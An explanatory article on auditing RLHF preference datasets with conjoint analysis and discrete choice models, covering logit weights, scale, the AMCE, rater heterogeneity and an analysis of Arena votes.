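# Auditing human preference datasets with conjoint and discrete choice methods

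## What is a preference dataset, and what does an audit of one measure?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a person's judgment of which response is better. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train those models partly on such judgments. The people who make them, called raters, include paid annotators and ordinary users who vote on a website. An audit of a preference dataset estimates how much its raters reward each property of a response, such as correctness, honesty, tone, length or formatting. The methods for estimating this are older than language models. Economists, market researchers and political scientists use conjoint analysis and discrete choice experiments to infer what people want in a medicine, a product or a candidate from their choices between whole options.

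A single record is short. The pair below comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early assistant at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers wrote both responses by hand for a test, so the pair is tidier than most, but its format is typical.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
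| Prompt | "Can you help me understand how US presidential election works?" |
| One response | "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer. Perhaps you can Google it?" |
| The other response | More than a hundred words of fluent explanation, beginning "Sure!", which put the number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250 |
| Judgment | The apology is better |

The true figures are 538 and 270. Most of Anthropic's records came from crowdworkers, who chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. They could also mark how strongly they preferred it. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and, for the rest, stored only which response was chosen and which was rejected.

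A developer then uses the records in two steps, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes for OpenAI's InstructGPT. About forty contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 to 36 in this case. OpenAI first used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt with one response and returns a number. Training adjusts the network until the preferred response in a pair tends to get the higher number, and the gap between the two numbers represents the log-odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. In the second step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them in place of human raters, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for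 moving too far from the original model. If the raters rewarded length, the language model drifts towards long answers, even if nobody intended that.

Developers can do without the raters when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives writing an engaging story as an example of a task that still needs them. Its dataset, from the chip company NVIDIA, contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators.

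### Why one vote does not reveal its reason

Bai and colleagues found three cases in their test where Anthropic's reward models confidently preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest apology for not knowing. The models may have learned this preference from crowdworkers' votes. Bai and colleagues raise another possibility, that the models had trained only on machine-written responses and the test answers were unfamiliar.

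Suppose a crowdworker had voted for the explanation too. It is longer, friendlier and better written than the apology, makes more of an attempt at the task, and cites a government website. The crowdworker may have liked any of these things, or may not have known how many electors there are. Anthropic did not expect its workers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. The dataset would contain the same record whatever the reason for the vote.

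Votes are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63%. Random voting would produce 50% agreement.

Thousands of votes reduce the noise, but comparing winners with losers one property at a time reveals little about why raters preferred the winners. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) made this comparison on Anthropic's public data. Winning responses averaged about 956 characters and losing ones 940. Refusals were about equally common in both groups, at 72–73%, and neither length nor similarity of meaning separated the groups. Length may still have mattered to these raters. If they liked long responses but long responses also contained more errors, the two effects could cancel in the averages.

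So an audit has to estimate several weights together. An attribute's weight is how much changing that attribute alone changes the log-odds that a rater picks the response. With these weights, a developer can check whether a warm tone and a few bullet points can offset a factual error, and consider whether the company wanted its raters to make that trade. The reward model does not show such trade-offs directly, because it combines honesty, tone, format, length and much else into one number, as Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training from human feedback. He describes the link between the data and the finished model's behavior as "largely unaudited".

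### Attributes, levels and profiles

An attribute is a property that can differ between options, and its levels are the values it can take. Take the election question again, with five attributes of two levels each:

| Attribute | One level | Other level |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | None | One: 250 electoral votes win the presidency |
| Uncertainty | Expresses no doubt | Admits doubt about a detail, such as which states bind their electors |
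| Tone | Neutral | Warm |
| Length | Short, about 80 words | Long, about 250 words |
| Formatting | Plain prose | Lists |

A profile is one complete combination of attribute values, for instance a correct, warm, short response in plain prose that expresses no doubt. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 profiles, and a design that uses all of them is a full factorial design. Sixteen of the profiles contain the error, and of those, eight are long and eight short, eight are warm and eight neutral, and format and expressed doubt are split evenly too. If every profile has an equal chance to appear, the other four attributes are balanced on average between responses with and without the error, so an auditor can compare how often raters pick each kind.

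The 32 profiles form 496 possible pairs. The responses differ in a single attribute in 80 of these pairs and in all five in 16. If a rater sees a short, correct, neutral response in prose beside a long, warm, bulleted one with the error, and picks the long one, that vote is as ambiguous as a vote on Anthropic's pair. But other raters will see the long, warm, bulleted response both with and without the error, and others will see the error in a short response. Their votes start to rule out some of the possible explanations.

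Some combinations are less natural than others. A response that gives the wrong number of electoral votes but admits doubt about that number differs from one that states the wrong number flatly, so the doubt in the table is about another detail.

The number of possible profiles grows quickly as a design adds attributes and levels. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Design, Implement, and Analyze a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Pérez-Troncoso, 2020) uses the example of a medicine described by its efficacy, side effects, dosing schedule, route of administration and price. Three of these attributes have three levels and two have two, which makes 108 profiles and 5,778 pairs. Researchers usually show each person a small selection of the pairs, and about 70% of published experiments use three to seven attributes.

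### Where the methods come from

The idea of splitting an overall judgment into contributions from its parts comes from mathematical psychology. A physicist can measure length by laying rods end to end, but preferences can't be physically combined in this way. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that preferences can still be measured from how a person orders combinations of attributes. The economist Gérard Debreu had reached a similar result in 1960. If the ordering meets certain consistency conditions, we can assign a number to each level of each attribute so that the sums reproduce the ordering. One condition is that a rater who ranks correct responses above faulty ones when both are short must also do so when both are long.

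Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea into marketing in 1971. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Green (1986) recalled that they had wanted a tool for estimating what consumers value, to complement existing techniques for mapping how consumers perceive products. He wrote that companies and consultants had run hundreds of studies by 1986. According to *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), the early studies mostly asked people to rate complete profiles, and the field later moved to asking them to choose, because choosing is closer to what people do when they buy something.

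Economists had meanwhile built a theory of how people choose. In a random-utility model, a person picks the option with the highest utility, part of which depends on the option's attributes and part of which the researcher cannot see. Daniel McFadden's 1974 paper formalized these models and introduced the multinomial logit, according to *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025). In *Design and Analysis of Simulated Consumer Choice or Allocation Experiments*, Louviere and Woodworth (1983) then combined this work with conjoint analysis by having people choose among designed profiles and estimating the weights from those choices with a model like McFadden's.

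Political scientists were the last to adopt conjoint analysis. In 2014 Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto showed that if a researcher assigns attribute levels at random, a simple comparison of averages recovers the effect of each attribute on the chance that an option is chosen, without a model of utility. They called this effect the average marginal component effect (AMCE).

*From Prompts to Preferences* treats choice-based conjoint analysis and the discrete choice experiment as the same thing, but *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis* (Louviere, Flynn and Carson, 2010) argues that only the choice experiment rests on an economic theory of behavior. An advantage of the choice experiment for preference data is that the formula inside a standard reward model is already a binary logit (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026), so an auditor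 can work in the units that the developer already uses. The auditor's model replaces the network's single opaque score with a sum of a few named terms.

### Logged votes and new experiments

An auditor can get the choices in two ways. The cheaper way is to start with logged votes, which are comparisons that somebody collected for another purpose. The auditor then measures the attributes of each response and fits a choice model. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) did this with 128,317 comparisons from Arena, a public website where a user types a prompt and sees responses from two anonymous models. The user can choose either response, declare a tie or reject both. Fradkin and colleagues computed or classified thirteen features of every response, including length, lists, tables and tone, and had a language model score its accuracy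 from 0 to 10. Accuracy was the most valued attribute, and style also mattered.

Such data come from real people with real questions, in quantities that few experiments could collect. Their weakness is that Arena picks the two models at random but does not randomize the attributes of their responses, such as length or correctness. An apparent effect of a property that the auditor measured may therefore be due to one that the auditor did not measure.

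The other way is to run an experiment. The auditor writes or edits responses so that their attributes vary by design, as in the 32 election profiles, and asks raters to choose between them. This breaks the link between length and accuracy. But the auditor gets fewer votes, the responses are not ones a model produced in normal use, and raters may behave differently in a study. Researchers on consumer choice have long faced the same decision between sales records and surveys. In *The Use of Mixtures of Market and Experimental Choice Data*, a study of how a transport organization weighs competing bids, Hensher, Louviere and Hansen proposed that historical and experimental data may have offsetting strengths, and that combining them could reduce forecast errors. The same reasoning applies to votes on chatbots. If logged votes and an experiment give similar weights, the result is harder to attribute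 to the flaws of either.

### Neither a purchase nor a survey answer

Conjoint and discrete choice methods assume that a choice expresses what the chooser wants. That assumption holds reasonably well for somebody buying a medicine, but less well for a paid annotator, who buys nothing and has no use for the response afterwards. The annotator's comparison also has no price. Pérez-Troncoso regards a price attribute as vital, because dividing any other attribute's weight by the weight of price converts it into a sum of money. Without a price, an audit of preference data can only express the value of one attribute in terms of another.

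Unlike respondents to an ordinary survey, who speak for themselves, Ouyang and colleagues' labelers had to infer what the user who wrote the prompt had intended. Annotators also follow written rules. Wang and colleagues told those who judged code to check whether it had enough comments and followed established style, and told those who judged other languages to penalize responses in the wrong one. Three to five people judged each pair, and the three judgments that agreed best were kept. This filtering could remove unusual preferences from the data before any model trained on it. The strength of the votes also differed between vendors. Annotators from one firm mostly called a response "better", while ratings from another firm's annotators clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the firms trained their annotators differently, though the second group may also have had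 easier prompts.

Arena's voters are more like customers because they ask their own questions. But they don't pay per answer, and voting is optional, so the data leave out everyone who read two responses without voting.

The weights in an audit describe a particular group of people doing a particular task, so who voted matters as much as how they were asked. At one point, roughly twenty crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* argues that even pooling votes from many people does not produce a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score depends on who was sampled and how the votes were combined.

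The annotation job can considerably affect the weights an audit finds. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told annotators to judge substance, and the paper reports that only 5.9% of their written reasons mentioned style. Written reasons don't always match what drove the choice, but if an audit of that dataset found a small weight on warmth, the guidelines would be an obvious possible cause. The same annotators might reward warmth heavily when using a chatbot for themselves.

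## How does a choice model turn votes into attribute weights?

An auditor chooses a formula that predicts each vote from the weighted attributes of the two responses, then finds the weights that best fit the votes. The usual formula is the binary logit, which follows from the assumption that raters pick the response with the higher utility.

### From utilities to probabilities

Call the two responses A and B. The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) writes the utility of each as a systematic part V plus a random part ε:

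U(A) = V(A) + ε(A)

V(A) is a weighted sum of attributes, for example 1.2 if the response is correct, plus 0.4 times its length, plus 0.2 if it has lists. The random term ε(A) covers everything else that moved the rater, from a well-turned sentence to a slip of the mouse. The rater picks A when U(A) is greater than U(B), which is the same as

ε(B) − ε(A) < V(A) − V(B)

The auditor never sees the random terms, so the most the auditor can state is the probability that this inequality holds. That takes an assumption about how the random terms vary. In the logit model, as Bierlaire's *Logit with multiple alternatives* sets out, each term is an independent draw from the same extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such draws follows the S-shaped logistic curve, so

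P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)]))

The log of the odds, log(P/(1 − P)), equals V(A) − V(B), so attribute weights are in log-odds. A weight of 1.2 on correctness means that correcting a response adds 1.2 to its log-odds of winning.

Only differences between the responses affect the model's predicted vote, so anything they share, such as the prompt or the rater's mood, cancels out. An audit therefore can't estimate whether raters enjoy hard questions, but it can estimate separate weights for response length on hard and easy questions.

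Estimation is simplest when pairs differ in one attribute. If raters pick the correct response in 77 of 100 pairs that are otherwise alike, the estimated weight for correctness is ln(77/23), or about 1.2. When several attributes vary together, software uses maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make the full set of votes most probable. At those weights, for example, the predicted number of wins for responses with lists equals the actual number among pairs where only one response has lists. If long responses usually have lists, the pairs where length and lists don't go together determine how much of the effect the model assigns to each.

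### The same formula in a reward model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for paired comparisons in 1952 that has the same form. It gives every item a score s, and the probability that A beats B is

exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s(A)) gives the logit formula again, with s in place of V. The only difference is that each score can take any value, whereas V must be a weighted sum of attributes. Unrestricted scores work well for chess players or chatbots, which meet many opponents. They are of little use for single responses, because most responses appear in very few comparisons and one response's score can't be used to predict another's. Reward models solve this by using a neural network to compute the score from the text. An auditor instead computes it from a handful of attributes, and can then predict votes on responses that no rater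 has seen. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a lecture handout, describes the same use in economics, where weights estimated from existing goods are used to predict demand for a new one.

Adding five to every score doesn't change either model's predictions. A reward of 3 can therefore be interpreted only by its difference from the reward for another response to the same prompt.

### A worked example

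Suppose an audit finds the weights in the first column below. Length is in standard deviations, a measure of how much response lengths vary across the dataset, and the plain response has average length.

| Attribute and weight | Correct, plain response | Wrong response, one standard deviation longer, with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Length: 0.4 per standard deviation | 0 | 0.4 |
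| Lists: 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of winning | 65% | 35% |

The difference in totals is 0.6, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.6)) is 0.65. So the wrong answer wins about a third of the time.

Dividing one weight by another gives a trade-off. Since 1.2/0.4 = 3, three standard deviations of extra length offset the error. This assumes that each extra standard deviation adds as much as the one before, but raters may well prefer longer answers only up to a point. An auditor can test for that by giving short, medium and long responses separate weights. The figure is also an extrapolation if no pair in the data differed in length by at least three standard deviations.

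### Scale

If every weight doubles, the difference becomes 1.2 and the correct response wins 77% of the time, but three standard deviations of length still offset the error. The raters make the same trade-offs as before, but more consistently.

Votes alone can't distinguish stronger preferences from less noise. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, writes the logit with a scale parameter μ that multiplies every weight, and points out that the data identify only the products of μ and the weights. Software sets μ to 1, so the estimated weights still include the scale. As μ approaches zero, the votes become coin flips, and as it grows, the response with the higher V wins nearly every time.

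Raw weights from two datasets are therefore not comparable. A correctness weight of 1.2 in one and 0.8 in the other could mean that the second group cares less about errors, or that its raters were hurried, the prompts were confusing, or the auditor left out more of what mattered to them. The agreement rates from OpenAI and Anthropic show how much noise could change the weights. If two raters each choose the favorite in a pair with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is the same for every pair, OpenAI's 73% agreement implies log-odds of about 1.65 for the favorite, and Anthropic's 63% implies about 1.13. Raters with identical trade-offs would then have weights about a third smaller in Anthropic's data. This is a rough illustration, because real pairs vary and the two companies measured agreement differently.

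Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for this problem in 1993. The auditor first fits each dataset separately, then fits both with a single set of weights, allowing one multiplier on all the weights for the second dataset. If the shared weights fit nearly as well, noise is enough to explain the difference, but a much worse fit means the two groups make different trade-offs. Comparing ratios such as 1.2/0.4 is a quicker check, because the scale cancels.

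### Why "importance" depends on the range

Even within one dataset, the largest weight does not necessarily belong to the most important attribute, because a weight's size depends on the unit of measurement. If the standard deviation of length is 120 words, the weight of 0.4 per standard deviation equals 0.0033 per word. The per-word weight looks negligible beside the 1.2 for correctness, though the raters' preferences are the same.

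Conjoint studies often avoid the problem of units by reporting each attribute's share of importance. They take the gap in utility between its best and worst levels and divide it by the sum of such gaps. But this depends on the levels that the researcher picked, as it does here for the same three weights:

| Lengths in the experiment | Correctness | Length | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 250 words | 61% | 29% | 10% |
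| 80 and 600 words | 38% | 55% | 6% |

An auditor could make raters seem to care mostly about length by including some very long responses, because an attribute's measured importance depends on its range in the study. Correctness has a range too, though it is harder to see. The weight on "one factual error" applies to the kinds of errors in the study, and a misspelled name would probably hurt a response less than a wrong dose of a medicine. A statement such as "an error of this kind offsets the gain from 360 extra words" is safer than a ranking of attributes.

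### Ties and "both bad"

The binary logit doesn't allow for ties. Auditors often drop them or count each as half a win, but a tie is evidence that the utilities were close. One way to use that evidence is to assume that raters declare a tie unless the utilities differ by more than some threshold, and to estimate the threshold along with the weights. With a threshold of 0.5, the correct response in the example wins 52% of the votes, the wrong one wins 25%, and 23% are ties.

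A vote that both responses are bad reflects their overall level of quality, not the gap between them. Two equally excellent responses and two equally terrible ones both have a utility difference of zero. To use these votes, an auditor can treat rejecting both as a third option with its own utility, much as economists do when they model shoppers who can leave without buying. Suppose rejecting both has the same utility as a plain wrong answer of average length. Raters would then reject a pair of such answers 33% of the time, and a pair of plain correct ones 13% of the time. If the auditor discards "both bad" votes, the remaining data can show which faults make a response lose comparisons but not which ones make it unacceptable.

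### When options resemble one another

With three or more options, the logit imposes a restriction called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ratio of any two options' probabilities depends only on those two options, not on what else is available. In Daniel McFadden's standard counterexample, travelers split evenly between a car and a red bus, and then the operator adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. Drivers have no reason to switch, so the car should keep half the travelers and the two buses should share the other half, but the logit predicts a third for each option.

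The error comes from assuming that the random terms are independent. Any unobserved factor that makes someone dislike the red bus makes them dislike the blue one too. The nested logit corrects this by grouping similar options and giving the group its own scale. In Bierlaire's *Nested logit*, the car's probability is 1/(1 + 2^r), where r is the overall scale divided by the scale within the bus group. This probability is a third when the scales are equal and approaches a half as the buses become perfect substitutes.

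OpenAI's labelers ranked up to nine responses at a time, so near-copies can distort their data in this way. Near-copies also cause problems in pairwise votes. If an essay and a copy of it with one spelling mistake each win half their votes against a very different response, Bradley-Terry predicts an even split when the two are compared with each other. But almost any rater who notices the mistake will choose the clean copy. The two texts share all their unmeasured qualities, so the random terms nearly cancel and a trivial difference decides the vote. For the same reason, an experiment that edits one attribute of a text may produce larger weights than votes on two independently written responses, even with the same raters.

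### Raters who want different things

So far every rater has had the same weights. Suppose instead that 60% of raters give correctness a weight of 2.0 and each standard deviation of length a weight of 0.1, while the other 40% give correctness 0.2 and length 1.0, and neither group cares about lists. In the earlier example, 87% of the first group and 31% of the second would choose the correct response, which is 65% overall, the same as before. A developer would probably want to know that 40% of raters prefer a longer answer to a correct one, but the overall figure doesn't show this.

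An auditor can look for such groups with a latent class model. The auditor chooses the number of groups, and the software estimates each group's size and weights from patterns in the votes. Nobody needs to know in advance which raters belong to which group. A mixed logit lets weights vary continuously between raters. The lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2* define its probabilities as ordinary logit probabilities averaged over a distribution of weights. Most applications assume that distribution is multivariate normal, according to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, which extends the model so that people can differ in scale as well as in what they value. Averaging over raters also means the model no longer assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, because raters who leave one option tend to switch to another with the attributes they like.

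Ignoring these differences between raters can distort even the average weight. If half the raters have a correctness weight of 3 and half have a weight of 0, the average is 1.5. When two responses differ only in correctness, 95% of the first half and 50% of the second pick the correct one, or 73% overall. An ordinary logit fitted to those votes estimates a weight of about 1.

Both models need several votes from each rater and a record of which rater cast each vote. A single vote for a long response could come from someone who always prefers length or from someone who was undecided. Ten votes from the same person make it easier to tell which. The choice of distribution also matters, because a normal distribution for the weight on correctness implies that some raters prefer errors, even if none do.

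### The average marginal component effect

*Causal inference in conjoint analysis*, by Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, defines the average marginal component effect (AMCE) as the average change in the probability that raters choose a response when one attribute changes level. The average is over the raters, the response's other attributes and the competing responses. The AMCE requires randomized attributes but no utility model.

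The calculation starts from marginal means. A marginal mean is how often raters choose a response with a given attribute level, whatever its other attributes. When raters must choose one of two responses, a marginal mean above 50% indicates that the level makes them more likely to choose a response. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in which 14,239 people each judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, uses marginal means as its main measure. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) write the AMCE as the difference between two marginal means.

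The weights from the worked example can be converted into AMCEs. Suppose an experiment randomizes correctness, lists and two lengths one standard deviation apart, with every combination equally likely. Raters would choose correct responses 63% of the time and wrong ones 37%, so the AMCE of correctness is 26 percentage points. Readers can easily mistake this for the chance that a correct response beats a wrong one, which is 76%. The marginal means of 63% and 37% are closer to 50% because half of all responses compete against one with the same level of correctness.

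Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, list three assumptions behind the estimate besides randomization. Votes must reflect how raters would respond to the profiles in front of them, earlier pairs must not influence later votes, and the order of the two responses must not matter. Under these conditions, an ordinary regression of the votes on the attribute levels recovers the average marginal component effects (AMCEs). This holds however raters combine attributes, even if they forgive an error only in a short response.

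The drawback of this freedom is that an AMCE applies only to a particular mix of profiles. If the two lengths in the experiment above were four standard deviations apart, the AMCE of correctness would fall from 26 to 22 points even though no rater's weights had changed, because length would determine the outcome of more comparisons and correctness fewer.

The effect can be much larger when attributes interact. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 1,583 Americans each chose between ten pairs of imaginary candidates. The original researchers had made all levels equally likely, so two-thirds of the Republicans were neutral on abortion or in favor of abortion rights. Among 296 real Republican legislators, three were. For congressional candidates, the AMCE of being a woman changed with the mix of profiles:

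| Mix of candidate profiles | Effect of being a woman, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All levels equally likely | −0.09 |
| Like real Republican legislators | −1.98 |
| Like real Democratic legislators | +5.69 |

The original study had concluded that gender hardly mattered in congressional races. The last two figures come from experiments that de la Cuesta and colleagues simulated using a model fitted to the original votes. They also calculated the effects directly from the original votes, by fitting a regression with interactions between attributes and averaging its coefficients according to the realistic mix. This gave a similar pattern with more uncertainty. For presidential candidates, the mix made little difference because gender barely interacted with the other attributes.

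The same problem would arise with the 32 election profiles described earlier. Half of them contain the error, but a deployed chatbot presumably gets the number of electors right far more often, and its long answers may nearly always have lists. If raters react differently to an error in a long, bulleted answer, the experiment's AMCE won't match the effect of errors in the chatbot's real output. De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend drawing profiles in realistic proportions, since correcting the proportions afterwards is less precise. They found that 88% of the political science articles they reviewed made all levels equally likely.

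### Does the AMCE show what most raters want?

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) proved in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an attribute can have a positive AMCE even when most people dislike it and everyone chooses rationally. Yet researchers often read a positive AMCE as a sign that most people like the attribute.

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of an attribute can be negative even when most raters prefer that attribute, all else being equal. For example, suppose two of three raters compare correctness first, then length, and choose the response with lists only if the responses tie on both. The third always chooses a response without lists if there is one. If each attribute has two equally likely levels, adding lists raises a response's chance of being chosen by each of the first two raters by 12.5 percentage points, because responses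 tie on correctness and length in only a quarter of comparisons. It lowers the chance with the third rater by 50 points. The AMCE of lists is the average of the three effects, about −8 points.

Defenders of the AMCE, including the three political scientists who introduced it, accept this result but regard it as a strength. The AMCE measures an attribute's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote. Candidates differ in many ways at once, so an attribute that people care about strongly changes more votes than one they barely notice. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if the two were otherwise identical, but handedness would almost never decide a real vote, so its AMCE would be near zero. The defenders add that a typical conjoint experiment has too few votes per person to estimate what fraction of people prefer an attribute. Abramson and colleagues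 offer a way to put upper and lower bounds on that fraction.

For preference data, the defenders' reading works well for predicting what a reward model will learn. A reward model trained on the three raters' pooled votes would learn to penalize lists because responses with lists lose more often, and the AMCE correctly predicts this. But the AMCE would mislead a developer who wanted to know whether most users like lists. An ordinary logit would have the same problem, since its single weight on lists would also be negative. The developer would need enough votes from each rater to estimate their preferences separately, or could show people pairs of responses that differ only in whether they use a list and count how many people choose each.

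## What can votes already collected show?

An audit of logged votes has four steps:

1. Measure the features of every response. A short program can count words and lists, but tone and accuracy call for a judgment, which auditors often get from a language model.
2. Subtract one response's features from the other's.
3. Fit a choice model to the differences. Include controls for other influences on the vote, such as which language model wrote each response and which response appeared on the right.
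4. Test the fitted model on votes set aside at the start. A model with hundreds of weights can match accidental patterns in the votes it was fitted to, but it won't find the same accidents in new ones.

### A choice model of Arena's votes

Fradkin and colleagues followed these steps with their 128,317 Arena comparisons, which date from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. All the prompts are in English, and 105 language models wrote the responses. The researchers fitted their model to 115,396 votes and kept the other 12,921 for testing.

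The thirteen style features are length; reading ease; counts of numbered lists, bulleted lists, headers and bold passages; the presence of a table, an emoji or a link; and positive tone, negative tone, assertive wording and tentative wording. One language model classified tone and wording. Another, GLM 5.2, scored accuracy from 0 to 10 under instructions to ignore style and helpfulness. A 10 means that every checkable claim is correct, and a 6 or 7 allows a minor error. For a response with nothing to check, such as a poem or an opinion, the score reflects consistency and whether the response followed the user's instructions.

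The choice model is a mixed logit with three options: pick one response, pick the other or reject both. Leaving out a small term for position on the screen, the systematic utility of a response is

V = style weights × style features + model effect − accuracy weight × L(score)

The model effect is a separate number for each of the 105 language models, and it accounts for whatever makes a model's responses popular beyond their measured style and accuracy. L(score) is the utility a response loses by scoring below 10. Fradkin and colleagues estimated each step down the scale separately, requiring only that a lower score never raises utility. The table gives some of the losses for an average user and prompt. It also gives the win rates that the logit formula predicts when a perfect response is compared with a flawed one that has the same style and model effect.

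| Score of the flawed response | Utility lost | Perfect response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |

Differences in accuracy matter most at the lower end of the scale. A response scored 7 wins 73% of the time against one scored 3, but a perfect response wins only 57% of the time against one scored 7.

A response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.39. The researchers measured length on a logarithmic scale, and judging by the spread of lengths in their sample, one standard deviation means roughly tripling the length. A drop in accuracy score from 10 to 7 lowers a response's total by 0.29, so the average user would choose a response that scores 7 over one that scores 10 slightly more than half the time if it were about three times as long.

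Accuracy also matters less on prompts whose winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted. An increase of one standard deviation in this tendency reduces the penalty for inaccuracy by 42%.

### How much users disagree

Users' tastes vary widely around the average weights. A response with a table beats an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the version without. The average user slightly likes emoji, but 46% of users dislike them. Users disagree most about links. The average user barely cares about them, but a user whose liking for links is one standard deviation above average picks the response with a link 81% of the time, compared with 17% for a user one standard deviation below. Users agree more about length, with only 9% preferring shorter responses. They also differ in how much weight they give accuracy, and some seem to give it none.

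Arena links few votes to the same user, so Fradkin and colleagues treated each vote as independent and used the third option, "both bad", to detect differences in taste. Suppose response A has a table and B does not, and then B gains one. If everyone felt the same about tables, B would take its extra votes from A and "both bad" in proportion to their shares. If tastes vary, B takes more of them from A, because many of the people who like tables were already choosing A.

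In simulated votes, this method estimated the larger differences between users to within about 5%, but its estimates of small differences were unreliable. It also can't distinguish two users with different tastes from one user who prefers a table one day and plain prose the next.

The researchers used the estimated tastes to simulate a service that picks among ten models' responses. Picking by each user's tastes beat the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 65% of simulated choices, while picking by the average user's tastes won 54%. Telling Gemini what the user liked worked about as well, winning 68%. However, links accounted for 42% of the gain from these instructions, and the choice model assigns value to a link whether or not it works. Anthropic's crowdworkers also often preferred responses with dead links. Training a model to maximize the estimated utility could therefore add links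 without adding useful information.

### Predicting votes the model has not seen

The published log-likelihoods show how much each part of the choice model improves predictions of the 12,921 test votes. Each log-likelihood can be converted into the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the users' votes, with a tie counted as half a vote for each response.

| What the forecast uses | Average probability of the actual vote |
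|---|---|
| Overall shares of the three outcomes | About 36% |
| Which language models wrote the responses | 37% |
| The same, plus style and accuracy with equal weights for all users | 39% |
| The full mixed logit | 40% |

The improvement is real, because it also appears in votes that weren't used to fit the model. But individual votes remain hard to predict, even with 200 estimated parameters.

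### Errors in the accuracy score

Any mistakes GLM 5.2 made in scoring accuracy also affect the weights. As a check, Fradkin and colleagues had a second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, score the responses in 1,400 comparisons. When they grouped the scores into low (0–3), middle (4–6) and high (7–10), the two models agreed on 81% of responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60. Agreement was highest on good responses. Claude Opus 4.8 put 91% of the responses GLM 5.2 had scored high in the same group, but only 46% of those it had scored in the middle.

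The two judges agreed less on which of two responses was more accurate, which is the comparison a choice model depends on. They picked the same response, or both called a tie, in 58% of comparisons. When neither called a tie, they picked the same response 84% of the time.

Random scoring errors make the estimated accuracy weight too small. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.76 in the check. If their errors are independent and equally large, about 76% of the variance in the scores reflects real differences in accuracy. But two answers to the same prompt are often right or wrong together, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the real variation and none of the noise. If the scores within a pair correlated at 0.4, for example, real differences in accuracy would account for (0.76 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 60%, of the variance in the score difference. In a simple linear model,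 the estimated accuracy weight would then be 60% of the true one.

If the accuracy score misses some of the ways in which longer responses are more accurate, the choice model credits part of the value of accuracy to length. The same can happen with other attributes. Disagreement between the judges was not significantly related to length, tables or emoji, which is reassuring. But comparing the judges can't reveal errors they share, such as accepting the same plausible falsehood.

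### Discovering features in the data

Fradkin and colleagues chose their features in advance, so they could not discover a preference they had not thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead learn the features from the responses. They convert each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from about four of its 32 features.

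The features begin as unlabeled numbers. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". Another language model then applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results correlate with the feature. Finally, a logit estimates how each feature predicts the votes, holding the difference in length fixed.

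Only that last step uses the votes. The earlier steps identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, which are all the ways the paired responses differ. Expressed preferences are the differences that predict votes. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, no number of votes can show whether raters prefer secular or traditional values.

Annotators for two datasets in the study, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's came from a single model asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in substance, such as whether they recommend concrete steps or a change of mindset. A developer can check how responses differ before paying for any votes.

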